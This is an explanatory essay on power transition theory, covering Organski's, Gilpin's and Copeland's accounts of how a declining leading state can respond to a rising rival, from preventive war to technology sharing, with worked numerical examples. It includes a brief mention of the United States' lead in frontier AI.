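# Power transition theory and the declining leader's choice between sharing and confrontation

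## What does it mean for a leading state to decline, and what can it do about it?

Power transition theory is a body of work in international relations about what happens when one great power catches up with another. Much of the debate is about the choice facing the strongest state when it expects a rival to become its equal in ten or twenty years. It can attack the rival, try to slow it down, make room for it or even help it along. Waiting is also a decision, because the stronger state's advantage in bargaining and fighting shrinks each year.

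Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, traces the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Levy was writing in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on the risk of war between the United States and China. A. F. K. Organski turned the idea into a theory in *World Politics* (1958). Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), and later Copeland, in the *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, built competing accounts. The three disagree even about which side starts the fighting.

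They also use different words for the same things. The leader, which Organski's followers call the "dominant state" and others call the "hegemon", is the most powerful state in the system. A rising state is one whose power grows faster than the leader's. It becomes a challenger only if it also wants to change the international order, meaning the rules, institutions and division of territory that the leader did most to establish. Satisfaction is how far a state accepts that order and its share of the benefits.

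### Relative decline

A leading state is in relative decline when it loses power compared with a rival, whatever happens to its power in absolute terms. It can therefore decline while getting richer. Suppose a leader has an economy of 100 units that grows by 2 percent a year, and a rival has one of 60 units that grows by 6 percent. After ten years the leader has 122 units and the rival 107. The leader's share of their combined output has dropped from 62.5 percent to about 53 percent, and the rival has grown from 60 percent of the leader's size to 88 percent. *Debates over Decline*, by Security in Context, describes the reverse case, in which a country goes into recession but still rises because its peers are in a worse one.

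Parity means rough equality of power. Levy's review gives the usual working definition: the rising state has reached 80 percent of the leader's power. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, likewise treats states within about 20 percent of each other as equals. The rival in the example reaches parity after seven and a half years and overtakes the leader after a little more than thirteen.

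Similar figures can support the opposite conclusion if we measure the absolute gap between the two states instead of their ratio. Suppose the rival starts at 20 units and the growth rates stay the same. Over ten years the gap widens from 80 units to 86, even though the rival grows from 20 percent of the leader's size to 29 percent. Joshua Shifrinson and Michael Beckley disagree about which measure matters for the United States and China. Shifrinson takes Beckley to imply that the United States is not declining, since its absolute lead is growing, and replies that theory and history support giving more weight to the relative distribution. If growth rates held steady, Shifrinson would be right in the end, because the faster-growing state would eventually catch up. But growth rates seldom hold steady for long, and in this example the absolute gap keeps widening for almost fourteen years.

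Economic output is also only the most convenient measure of power. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent use it in *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, published in *International Security*, where a great power is in "acute relative decline" if it drops a place in the ranking by share of world output and stays down for at least five years. The test is clear but detects decline late. The leader in the first example would not lose its place until the fourteenth year, long after it had to choose.

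Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects more fundamentally to this measure. It shows no decline in China during the famine of the Great Leap Forward, or in the United States at any time since 1870. It also misses Germany before 1914, whose leaders were acutely aware that Russia was gaining on them. Zelikow would rather look for moments when a country held a great debate about its own decline, because decline is partly a matter of belief. That seems right for explaining the leader's choice, since a government acts on its forecast. But forecasts are often wrong. Zelikow himself cites Samuel Huntington's count of five waves of American "declinism" between the 1950s and 1988, the last just before the Soviet Union collapsed.

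Governments may also fear one particular capability more than a rival's total power. Levy's *Preventive War* gives the example of Japan in 1904, which worried about the railway that would let Russia move forces to East Asia. In 1914, Germany worried most about the army Russia would have by 1917. Changes like these come in steps, and a country's share of world output hardly reflects them.

### Why losing ground is dangerous

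No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so each state has to look after its own safety. Falling to second place therefore threatens a leading state's safety as well as its pride and wealth. The leader also cannot know what its rival will want in twenty years, under a government that does not yet exist. Levy writes that a declining state fears losing bargaining leverage, facing greater demands as its adversary grows stronger, and risking a later war on worse terms.

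A promise from the rising state does not remove the leader's fear. The rival may sincerely promise at 60 units to respect the leader's alliances and trade routes, but at 107 units it has less reason to keep its word, and the leader is less able to make it do so. A state that will be stronger later cannot commit now to not using that strength, which theorists call the commitment problem.

Scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. MacDonald and Parent, in *Twilight of the Titans*, argue that rising states have good reasons to keep the peace, because a great war would put their growth at risk, and that their growth may stall anyway. A leader also has much less to fear from a rival's growth if it thinks the rival is broadly satisfied. Britain did not go to war to stop the United States from passing it at the end of the nineteenth century.

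### Preventive and preemptive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The state faces no immediate attack, but wants to fight soon rather than risk a worse war in the future. This differs from a preemptive war, in which a state that would prefer no war at all believes an attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first.

A declining state may still prefer that the other side move first. In Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's growing power but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. Zelikow, however, writes that in early July the German chancellor was not planning a preventive war and was only trying, "not very thoughtfully", to support Austria-Hungary. Evidence that German leaders feared Russia fits both accounts, which shows how hard it is to identify a preventive war even a century later.

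Some scholars use the term more loosely, for any action against a grave future threat, including a loss of status or a breakdown of the international order. Levy limits it to military force used against an adverse shift in military power. This narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes force from the leader's other responses. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, so a "preventive war" is one in which that motive was the main cause among several.

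### The options

Walker argues in *Strategies of Prevention* that a declining leading state has a range of responses, and he objects to treating its decision as a choice between war and no war. The main responses run from hard to soft, depending on how harshly they treat the rival.

The most forceful option is a military strike, which can be a full preventive war or a raid on a single target, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. A strike is appealing because it directly targets the cause of the decline. It loses most of this appeal against a rival with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after any attack.

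A leader that chooses denial withholds the technology, know-how or resources behind its advantage, for example through export controls, but does not use force. Gilpin argues that the spread of techniques from advanced states to less advanced ones plays a critical part in the decline of leaders, but he does not list withholding them as a separate option. A leader that chooses containment builds up its arms and gathers allies to limit what the rival can do with its strength.

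A declining leader can retrench by cutting its foreign commitments and military spending to match its reduced means. Gilpin attributes part of the Byzantine Empire's long life to its withdrawal from western provinces that were costly to defend.

A declining leader can also make concessions. Status accommodation gives the rising state recognition, rank or a voice in institutions, but doesn't transfer any material capabilities. Bargaining over territory or rules gives up something more substantial. In the 1890s Britain settled the border between Venezuela and British Guiana as the United States wished, and in effect accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. Proposals often combine the two kinds of concession. Steve Chan, whose book is the subject of the 2020 reviews, wants the United States to accommodate China's rising status. As Ja Ian Chong describes the proposal in DiCicco and colleagues,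 it also includes less support for Taiwan and acceptance of Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas.

Sharing is the least confrontational option. The leader gives its rival access to the technology, know-how or resources that made the leader strong. The nearest example in Gilpin is Rome, which took the Goths into the empire to help defend its frontiers and taught them military techniques that they later used against it. The Goths were Rome's allies at the time, so the case shows the danger of sharing better than why a leader would share with a rival.

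Reform at home aims to raise the leader's own growth and can be combined with any other response, so it does not fit on this scale. Gilpin thought it the most satisfactory response, but one that aging societies rarely manage.

Governments combine these options. Before the First World War, Britain gave way to the United States in the Caribbean, made an alliance with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. This bargaining and retrenchment elsewhere let it concentrate more of its strength on containing Germany.

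### Why sharing is different

Sharing technology differs from most other concessions because it changes how strong the rival will be later. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units and the rival has 60. If the leader grants the rival a seat on a council, growth rates don't change and the rival still overtakes the leader after about thirteen years. If shared technology raises the rival's growth from 6 percent to 8, the rival overtakes the leader after nine years. If withholding the technology holds the rival's growth down to 4 percent, overtaking takes 26 years.

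Ceding territory can work like sharing, since a province with mines or factories adds to the rival's strength as well as its prestige. The result of sharing also depends on what the leader gets in return. If an exchange of technology adds one percentage point to both growth rates, the rival overtakes the leader at almost the same date, and both countries are richer by then. But the leader cannot take the knowledge back if relations turn bad.

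Rauch draws two pieces of advice for the leader from power transition theory. The leader should keep the power gap from closing and, if the rising state is not deeply dissatisfied, give that state a stake in the existing order. Sharing may help give the rising state that stake, but it also helps close the gap. Denial can keep the gap open while giving the rising state a new grievance.

### Three theories of who fights

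The three theories differ on where the danger comes from, and so on what the leader should worry about.

| Theory | Who starts the war | What triggers it | What the leader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and his successors | A dissatisfied rising state | Parity or overtaking | Keep the gap open, or reduce the rising state's dissatisfaction |
| Gilpin | Either side | An order that no longer matches the distribution of power | Find more resources, or cut costs by preventive war, expansion to safer frontiers or retrenchment, which includes alliances and concessions |
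| Copeland | The dominant military power, once it is declining | Decline that looks deep and inevitable | Take harder measures the worse the expected decline, up to war; concessions cost it strength it may need |

Gilpin's entry is contentious. Copeland groups him with Organski, as a theorist who expects the rising state to attack, while MacDonald and Parent group him with Copeland, as a theorist of preventive war by the declining state. Gilpin's book supports both readings. He calls preventive war the "first and most attractive response" to decline, but he also expects a rising state to push for change as the costs of doing so fall. His main subject is what he calls hegemonic war, a war that decides which state leads and sets the rules, regardless of which side starts it. Levy, in his review for DiCicco and colleagues, treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining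 one as two separate ways a shift in power can lead to war.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies lead in building them, and Chinese companies are their closest competitors. So researchers and officials now ask whether that lead counts as power under these theories, and whether the United States should defend it by force, deny China the means to catch up, or share some of what it has.

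## Why did Organski expect the challenger to start the war?

In *World Politics* (1958), Organski argued that a wide gap in power between the leader and everyone else kept the peace, that war became likely as the gap closed, and that the weaker state was the likelier attacker. This was almost the reverse of the usual view among diplomats and scholars at the time, which was that an even balance of power kept the peace. In that view, every state wants as much power as it can get and attacks weaker states when it sees a chance. While the great powers, or their alliances, are about equally strong, nobody can count on winning and peace holds. War becomes likely when one side pulls ahead, and the stronger side attacks.

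Organski's disagreement with balance-of-power theorists stems from their different views of where power comes from. In *The War Ledger*, a statistical study first published in 1980, Organski and Kugler (1981) point out that balance-of-power theorists treat a state's own resources as more or less fixed. In their view, a state that wants to be stronger must find allies or break up its enemies' alliances. Organski thought that states grew strong mainly by industrializing, which takes decades and which foreigners can do little to stop.

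### The argument of 1958

Before a country industrializes, it has only potential power, however many people live there. During industrialization its output and population grow, and its government gets better at raising taxes and armies. Power grows fastest in this middle stage and slows once the economy matures. According to the encyclopedia article *Power Transition*, the key to modern international politics is that countries go through this process at different times. A large country that starts late can overtake a smaller one that started early, as Germany and the United States overtook Britain.

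Chadwick (2002), summarizing a later version of the theory by Ronald Tammen and colleagues, lists the components of power as population, productivity and political capacity, meaning a government's ability to control the resources inside its country. Population changes most slowly and political capacity fastest. A government that learns to tax and organize can therefore increase its country's power much sooner than a higher birth rate would.

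Organski pictured the ranking as a pyramid, with the leader at the top, a few great powers below it, and the middle and small powers below them. The leader had arranged the rules of the international order to suit itself and its friends. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War*, gives the example of international organizations in which the leader and its allies hold a disproportionate share of the votes. A state that grew strong later had no say when these rules were made and found the benefits already handed out. Organski expected the leader to offer such newcomers only a small part of what it enjoyed.

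Organski expected the challenger to attack because only a dissatisfied state close to parity has both a motive for war and a reasonable chance of winning one. Small dissatisfied states would lose a war against the leader, so they put up with the international order. A strong state that is satisfied has no reason to overturn it. The leader is strong enough to fight but already has the order it wants.

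Organski thought that one country could overtake another peacefully, and that this was more likely if the newcomer rose slowly, the leader was flexible, the two countries were friendly, and the newcomer was willing to keep the existing rules. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that in 1958 he foresaw China's rise but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Later commentators have often left out his conditions for a peaceful outcome. Rauch cites the political scientist Christopher Layne's claim that ascending powers have always challenged the leading state, and argues that it is wrong both as history and as an account of the theory.

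### The test in *The War Ledger*

Organski and Kugler tested the argument on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (Organski and Kugler 1986), the codebook for their data, describes these as wars in which major powers took an active part, fought all out or risked losing territory or population. For this test they measured power by gross national product, the total value of what a country produces in a year, and counted two states as equal at the usual threshold of 80 percent.

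They then looked at pairs of "contenders" (the strongest state and the few others that could plausibly compete with it) over periods of about twenty years. Their results for the twenty cases were as follows.

| Relative power of the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

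There are no wars in the first row, where balance-of-power theorists would expect them. The six equal pairs in the second row also stayed at peace, so equality alone did not lead to war. All the wars came where one contender was overtaking another, and only half of those cases ended in war. Under Organski's theory, satisfaction would explain why the other half stayed at peace, but he and Kugler did not measure it in this test.

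Twenty cases are very few. If the five war entries were spread at random among the twenty, all five would land in the last row about once in 62 tries. But the five entries come from only four wars, and if they represent three independent events, the same pattern would occur by chance about once in nine or ten tries.

Which states count as contenders also matters. Organski and Kugler did not count the peaceful American overtaking of Britain as a transition between contenders, because the United States chose to stay out of European politics long after it had become the strongest country. Rauch agrees that this was not really a peaceful power transition and would call it a "missed" or "eschewed" one. He proposes adding a variable, "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has its own plan for the international order, and whether it is ready to use force. This distinction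 is sensible but makes prediction harder, since a government in London in 1890 would have had to judge whether the Americans would still want to stay out thirty years later.

### Before or after overtaking?

Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it had overtaken the leader. From the data in *The War Ledger*, he and Kugler concluded that war came after the challenger had overtaken the leader, but both versions have problems.

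An attack before overtaking is hard to explain because the challenger gains relative power by waiting. In the earlier example of a leader with 100 units and a faster-growing rival with 60, the rival has 82 percent of the leader's power in the eighth year, just after reaching parity. If it waits ten more years, it has 120 percent. To attack early, it needs a reason to hurry, such as a fear that its growth will stall or that the leader will strike first.

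If the challenger attacks after overtaking the leader, it is the stronger state. This contradicts the claim, which Organski and Kugler repeat at the start of their book, that the weaker power is more likely to attack. It also makes the prediction look much more like that of balance-of-power theory. A clearly stronger challenger might also get most of what it wants by demanding it. Defenders of the theory can reply that states can keep their privileges after losing the power that created them, and that they rarely give up rules they profit from willingly. This is plausible, but it makes the leader's refusal to yield as much a cause of the war as the challenger's ambition.

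The answer can also depend on which pair of states one compares. In 1914, Germany feared Russia's growth but was itself rising relative to Britain. Its decision to fight could therefore be seen as a challenger's bid to overtake Britain or as a preventive war against Russia.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the whole body of power transition research using the ideas of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos accepted that scientists protect a theory's core by changing the assumptions around it. He counted a change as progress if it led to new predictions that survived testing, and as degeneration if it only explained away failures. DiCicco and Levy judged the research generally progressive, but found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when the wars begin, who starts them, and what mechanism causes them. Those are the points a leader would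 most want to know about, and a theory can be right that parity is dangerous but still predict poorly which government will act and in which decade.

### Later tests and the problem of satisfaction

Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, applied the theory to 1648–1815, before most of Europe industrialized. This required dropping Organski's assumption that states gain power only by growing at home. Kim combined army size, population and sea power into an index, then added the support each state could expect from its allies. Kim found that great power war was most likely when a challenger and its allies had caught up with the leader and its allies.

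Kim's estimate implies that the odds of war are about 14 times as high when two states are equal as when the weaker has only 0.15 of the stronger's strength, the lowest ratio in these data. This multiple is the same whatever the starting odds, so a pair of states with a 5 percent chance of war at the lowest ratio would have a 43 percent chance when equal. Let *x* be the weaker side's strength divided by the stronger side's. With every other term set to zero, the estimated probability of war is 1/(1 + e^(−3.139*x*)), which rises from about 62 percent at the lowest ratio to 96 percent at equality. Those levels are far too high to read as ordinary risks, because zero is an arbitrary value for the other terms.

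These numbers are rough. Kim split each large war into pairs of states, including ten for 1800–1815 alone, and warns that the pairs are not independent and that the significance tests are only a guide. The list of great powers also leaves out Austria and Prussia, two of the main combatants of that period, for lack of naval data. The result still matters for the leader's choice because, if allies count, a leader that cannot slow its rival's growth can widen the gap by recruiting more allies, and can lose its lead quickly if they change sides.

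Satisfaction is harder to measure than power because it depends on what governments want. The easy method, calling a state dissatisfied because it went to war, makes the theory true by definition. Kim instead compares alliances, treating a challenger as satisfied if it has much the same allies as the leader and dissatisfied if it doesn't. Alliances can be compared before a war begins, but states also choose allies out of fear. The Soviet Union allied with Britain in 1941 because Germany had invaded, and the alliance was hardly a sign that Stalin had come to accept the British-made order.

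Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, took unusually fast growth in the challenger's military spending, faster than the leader's, as a sign that the challenger was committed to changing the order. They also argued that the world contains several regional hierarchies, each with its own leader, and found that parity combined with a build-up made war more likely in South America as well as among the great powers. DiCicco and Levy single out Lemke's idea of multiple hierarchies as real progress because it produced many new cases to test. Military spending is a doubtful measure of satisfaction, though. A state may arm because it fears the leader, and any state that plans a war is likely to arm first, so the measure may partly reflect preparations for the war it is meant to help predict.

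Lemke's regional boundaries are also a problem. In the MIT master's thesis *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg (2009) points out that Lemke's method puts China and India in separate regions because of the Himalayas, although they fought a war in 1962 when they were close to parity. Fogg would replace regions with a sliding scale on which two states matter more to each other the stronger they are and the closer together they are.

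### What this leaves the leader to do

If power comes mostly from a country's own population, economy and government, the leader has little control over how fast a rival grows. It can mainly influence whether the rival is satisfied with the international order. Rauch concludes that governments should watch rising states for signs of dissatisfaction and avoid policies that might create it. Containing a state that was content with the order could turn it into the challenger the leader feared.

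But the benefits that would satisfy a rising state come largely out of the share that the leader and its allies now enjoy, and Organski expected leaders to be unwilling to give up much. The leader also cannot easily tell whether a concession has worked, since a rival that plans to challenge it later has a good reason to seem content now.

In Organski's theory, the leader has almost no motive to attack because it made the international order and profits from it. Organski and his successors therefore treat the leader as satisfied by definition. Rauch disputes this because a leader's interests and the order can both change. He notes that the United States has often defied the rules of an order it largely created.

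The conclusion fails even if the leader is perfectly satisfied, because it may expect to lose the order that satisfies it. Suppose the leader values keeping the order at 100. A war now would cost 30 and the leader would win four times out of five, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50. A war at parity would cost 50 and the leader would win half the time, so fighting then is worth 0.5 × 100 − 50 = 0. If *d* is the chance that the rival will turn out to be dissatisfied and fight at parity, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *d*). The leader therefore does better to fight now if it thinks *d* is above one half. The rival's satisfaction determines whether the rival will want war later and, through the leader's estimate of it, whether the leader wants war now.

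Fogg offers some evidence that states do act on this motive. The thesis covers more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001 and finds that the state seeking change does not usually provoke the war. It also finds that war is more likely when relative power shifts faster, as one would expect if declining states feel they are losing their chance to act. Most of these pairs are nothing like a world leader and its main rival, so the result is only suggestive for that case. Lemke partly defends the traditional view by arguing that the rising state usually provokes the war even when the other side begins it. That may well be true of some wars, but "provoking" is such a loose term that it could cover almost any preventive attack.

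Organski and Kugler doubted that nuclear weapons make striking much less attractive. They found that states in nuclear crises did not behave as deterrence theory predicts, and they argued that nuclear arsenals had not changed the structure of power. They thought the Cold War could stay cold because the Soviet economy never came close to the American one, whereas deterrence theorists credit nuclear weapons. The Soviet case cannot settle the matter because the Soviet Union had both a large arsenal and a much smaller economy. A leader would still be reckless to assume that a nuclear-armed rival could not retaliate.

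A better argument against striking comes from another part of *The War Ledger*. Organski and Kugler compared the growth of the countries that fought the world wars with the path each would have followed in peacetime. The losers suffered enormous damage but returned to that path in less than two decades. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

In the example of the two growing economies, the rival would overtake the leader after about thirteen years of peace. If the leader wins a war today and the rival returns to its old growth path within twenty years, the victory delays the overtaking by seven years at most, even if the war does the leader no harm. Striking is also worth less when victory brings only a delay. If the leader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will be dissatisfied, waiting is worth 40, and a war that settled the matter for good would be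 worth 50. But if victory only postpones the same gamble, striking is worth 0.8 × 40 − 30 = 2, plus whatever the leader gains from a few more years in the lead.

Victory can sometimes change how satisfied the rival is with the international order. Germany recovered from the First World War more resentful of that order than before, and it was at war again within twenty-one years. After the Second World War, the victors occupied West Germany and Japan and oversaw new constitutions there. Both countries recovered quickly as allies of the United States.

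## What options did Gilpin see for a declining leader?

In Organski's theory, the leading state can do little except watch whether its rival is content. Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, thought the state's more pressing problem was that its position cost more to maintain each decade and its ability to pay did not keep up. Most of the options he discusses in *War and Change in World Politics* are therefore ways to bring the leader's costs and resources back into balance.

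Gilpin had the United States in mind. Benjamin Cohen, who taught alongside him, recalls in *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (Danspeckgruber, 2012) that Gilpin turned from nuclear strategy to economics because of the recovery of Europe and Japan, the breakdown of the postwar monetary system and the energy crisis.

### Why an international order stops working

Gilpin borrowed a model from economics in which a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. It keeps expanding until the cost of the next step equals the benefit. The system is in equilibrium when no powerful state expects a net benefit from changing it. Governments need not calculate these costs and benefits, as long as they behave roughly as if they did.

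Power, by which Gilpin means military, economic and technological capabilities, grows faster in some states than in others, so what a state would gain or lose by challenging the leader changes over time. Suppose a rising state would gain 10 from new trade rules, but would lose 15 by forcing the leader to accept them today and only 8 by doing so after a decade of growth. The rising state will tolerate the old rules now and challenge them later, even though its aims haven't changed. Organski's theory relies on distinguishing satisfied rising states from dissatisfied ones, but in Gilpin's model a state may seem satisfied only because it would still lose more than it gained by objecting.

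Meanwhile the borders, rules and trading arrangements stay much as the last great settlement left them. Gilpin calls this mismatch disequilibrium. It can end peacefully, but he thinks it has usually ended in hegemonic war. His examples include the Peloponnesian War, Rome's second war with Carthage, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon, and the two world wars. The winners write a new settlement, which uneven growth then begins to undermine.

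Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, distinguished hegemonic wars from the more common kind, in which governments react to each other's moves until they lose control. He wrote that an unstable distribution of power is necessary but not sufficient for a hegemonic war. His 1981 book describes three conditions that tend to come first: states can no longer expand without colliding, at least one great power comes to fear that its position will worsen with time, and events start to escape anyone's control. The fear of a worsening position drives a declining leader to fight to limit its losses, with little hope of gain.

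### Prestige

Gilpin uses "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, above all military power. It is what other states believe about a country's strength and its willingness to use it, a narrower idea than "status" in later research. He calls prestige the everyday currency of international relations because it lets states settle disputes without fighting. If both sides agree on who would win a war, the weaker side gives way.

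States earn prestige mainly by winning, and their reputations change more slowly than their strength. For a while, a declining leader can therefore receive more deference because of its past victories than its forces could now compel, while a rising state receives less than its strength warrants. Gilpin quotes the economist Ralph Hawtrey, who thought that a country will fight when it believes its prestige has fallen below its real strength. The lag in reputation gives the leader some time to adjust, but any visible cutback may prompt other states to revise their estimates of its strength at once.

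### Why leading is expensive

A leader has to pay for armed forces, subsidies to allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the world economy. Gilpin divides a country's income into protection, consumption and investment, and argues that the first two shares tend to grow as a society ages. Suppose a leader spends 10 percent of its income on protection, 70 percent on consumption and 20 percent on investment. If protection rises to 15 percent and voters refuse to consume less, investment drops by a quarter and later growth slows. Something like this happened to the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century. Defense taxes raised the price of food, so workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods lost their markets.

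Gilpin attributes decline partly to causes inside the country. Growth slows as the gains from old innovations run out, the best weapons become more expensive, public and private consumption rise, and workers move into services, where productivity improves more slowly. He also thinks that affluence makes people less willing to sacrifice for the state, though he warns against taking moralists at their word. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Gilpin concedes that spending on protection had taken a smaller share of national income in modern times than in the past.

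Other costs come from abroad, as rivals grow stronger and allies let the leader pay for defending the order because they know it will do so for its own sake. Gilpin cites an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that, adjusted for inflation, Britain's yearly military spending in the 1860s was only 1 or 2 percent of what the United States spent in the 1950s and early 1960s. The United States paid first from its trade surplus and gold reserves and later by printing dollars, which its allies agreed to hold. Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, stresses that in this theory being a hegemon itself shifts capabilities toward other states.

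### How the leader's technology spreads

The most important of these shifts comes from the spread of the leader's own methods. Ikenberry summarizes the theory in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2014 collection of essays on Gilpin's book, and names the diffusion of technology and production as the force that redistributes power.

Gilpin argues that technology is expensive to create but usually spreads easily afterward. Neighbors copy what they see, empires train their subjects, and skilled people emigrate. The Mongols, for example, used Chinese metallurgy to help conquer China. At that time a people could adopt a new weapon without much industry. A modern state needs a scientific and industrial base to do so, but the world market helps to build one. Open trade at first concentrates wealth in the most efficient economy, but over time trade, foreign investment and technology transfer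 create new centers of growth. A leading state's companies therefore pass on much of its advantage through ordinary business, whatever its government prefers.

Latecomers also have some advantages over the leader. They can adopt the newest proven methods without paying for the research, they have lower costs, and they have less invested in old equipment. They can also skip stages. Gilpin borrows Leon Trotsky's example of peoples who went straight from bows to rifles. But societies do not always learn from others. The medieval Muslim empires made little use of artillery, and rulers in premodern Japan kept advanced weapons out because they feared arming the lower classes.

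Gilpin concludes that a leader can slow the spread of its technology but cannot prevent it in the long run, citing Greek fire, nuclear energy, the spinning jenny and electronic computers. Greek fire, an incendiary weapon that the Byzantines used against ships, is an odd example because they guarded the recipe so well that historians still do not know exactly what was in it. For any government, a secret that lasts for centuries is effectively permanent, so knowing that technology always spreads is of little use to a leader without some idea of how fast. Gilpin gives no rates, although he thinks that American primacy came under strain sooner than Britain's partly because American technology spread so quickly.

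A simple model shows what slowing the spread could achieve. Suppose the leader's productivity grows at a rate *g*, and the rival closes a share *c* of the remaining gap each year by imitation. The rival's productivity then settles at *c*/(*c* + *g*) of the leader's. If *g* is 2 percent and *c* is 10 percent, the rival settles at 83 percent. Controls that halved the rate of imitation would hold it at 71 percent. The leader could get the same result by doubling its own rate of innovation, and both countries would then grow faster. In this model the rival never passes the leader in productivity, because it only imitates. A large enough rival can still pass the leader in total output, and one with one and a half times the leader's population would do so in all three cases.

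Secrecy also does nothing to ensure that the next important inventions are made at home. Gilpin notes that innovations cluster in one country and then another. Britain led in steam, iron and textiles; Germany rose with the electrical, steel and chemical industries; and the United States rose with cars, electronics and petrochemicals. In his view, imperial China lasted so long partly because it usually stayed ahead of its neighbors in technology and organization.

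How much a leader gives up by sharing a technique depends on how soon its rival would master it anyway, although Gilpin does not draw this conclusion himself. If the rival would need only two years, the leader gives up a two-year advantage and can ask for something in return. Sharing a technique that the rival would need thirty years to master gives away most of the advantage the leader could hope to keep.

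### Finding more resources

A declining leader can raise more resources or cut the cost of its commitments, and Gilpin says leaders prefer the first option. The usual methods are higher taxes at home and tribute from abroad, and both can provoke revolt. The French monarchy's attempt to raise taxes to meet the British challenge helped set off the revolution of 1789, and Athens's allies rebelled when it demanded more tribute. Governments therefore turn to inflation or try to improve their terms of trade, but these methods also cause hardship.

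The better way is to use existing resources more efficiently. Venice did this for centuries, moving money between defense and investment as conditions changed. Revolutionary France gained a new resource by conscripting its citizens in large numbers, which Europe's aristocracies had been afraid to do. But such reforms threaten the many people in a declining society who benefit from the old arrangements.

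### Cutting the cost

Gilpin ranked preventive war as the most attractive way to cut costs because it removes the cause of the rising costs while the leader still has the military advantage. Expansion and retrenchment let the rival keep growing. He adds that when statesmen thought they had to choose between decline and war, they usually fought.

Gilpin thought a declining leader would be tempted to go to war against a rising challenger, but he considered this dangerous. A government that starts such a war soon loses control of it, and the two sides may exhaust each other, which would benefit a third state on the edge of the system. His account of diffusion further weakens the case for war. Victory does not stop knowledge from spreading, so another challenger may appear even if the defeated one never recovers.

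Gilpin thought a declining leader could save money by expanding. His examples are Rome's later conquests, which pushed the frontier out to lines that were cheaper to defend, and Britain's piecemeal conquest of India to remove threats on its borders. The danger is that each new frontier needs defending too, and successful states find it hard to stop expanding.

One way for a declining leader to retrench is to abandon some commitments, as the United States began to do under President Nixon when it told its allies to take on more of their own defense. Another is to share the burden with a less threatening power. In the American opening to China, for example, the United States weakened its commitment to Taiwan and sought Chinese help against the Soviet Union. Gilpin thought that alliances were of limited use because the stronger partner tends to carry more than its share of the burden, the weaker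 one may drag it into quarrels, and each additional ally reduces the benefits to the others.

Gilpin thought the third form, concessions to the rising state itself, was the most difficult. A concession shows other states that the leader is weaker than they had supposed. Allies may then seek terms with the rising state, and rivals may press for more concessions. But a leader that concedes only when a threat or defeat forces it to will lose even more prestige. Gilpin concludes that declining powers seldom retrench. He supports this judgment with examples, whereas MacDonald and Parent later counted cases.

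Timing makes the problem worse. Gilpin takes this point from E. H. Carr, the British historian who defended appeasement on the eve of the Second World War. In the 1920s Germany was disarmed and could not enforce its demands, so Britain and France had no reason to meet them. Once it could, it wanted more and took concessions as a sign of weakness. A leader that follows Carr's reasoning should concede early, while a concession still looks generous, but that is also when voters and allies can least see the need for it.

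Before 1914 Britain settled with its other rivals but not with Germany. Gilpin explains that neither country could compromise over naval strength without making its safety depend on the other. He distinguishes changes within an international system, which can happen peacefully, from a change in who runs it. The United States, for example, tolerated an enormous transfer of wealth to the oil-exporting countries in the 1970s partly because two of the main ones, Iran and Saudi Arabia, were its allies and did not challenge its leadership. Gilpin knew of no dominant power that had willingly handed over leadership of the system to avoid a war. If he is right, concessions can satisfy secondary rivals and gain time against the main one, but they are unlikely to settle who leads.

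### The Cold War as a test

In his 1981 book, Gilpin described the United States as a declining leader, with the classic symptoms of inflation, high taxes and balance-of-payments trouble, and the Soviet Union as the rising challenger. Ten years later the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the superpowers had not fought. Kirshner (2014), in *Gilpin approaches War and Change*, argues that the book's logic pointed to hegemonic war and was wrong. He finds its cautiously optimistic epilogue out of place after such pessimistic chapters.

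Gilpin misjudged which superpower was in more trouble, but that mistake does not necessarily disprove his theory of decline. He also foresaw some of the Soviet Union's problems. In the epilogue, he described its sluggish economy, the growing powers on every side, and the subject peoples who might break away, and he warned that its rulers might react with force.

In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government let its allied governments in eastern Europe fall, although it still had one of the world's largest armies. This is harder for the theory to explain, because it was retrenchment on a vast scale by a declining great power, and Gilpin thought such states seldom retrenched. It is an imperfect test, since the Soviet Union was never the leading state.

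One defense of Gilpin is that he never said war was certain. Wohlforth reads the theory as conditional, and Gilpin's 1988 article supports that reading. Gilpin is less careful in places in the book, as when he writes of the cycle of war and decline that "it has always been thus and always will be", though he then allows that people might learn to manage change peacefully. Most contributors to Ikenberry's collection reject a rigid cycle. The conditional version is more believable, but a theory that allows for both war and peace needs to explain what decides between them.

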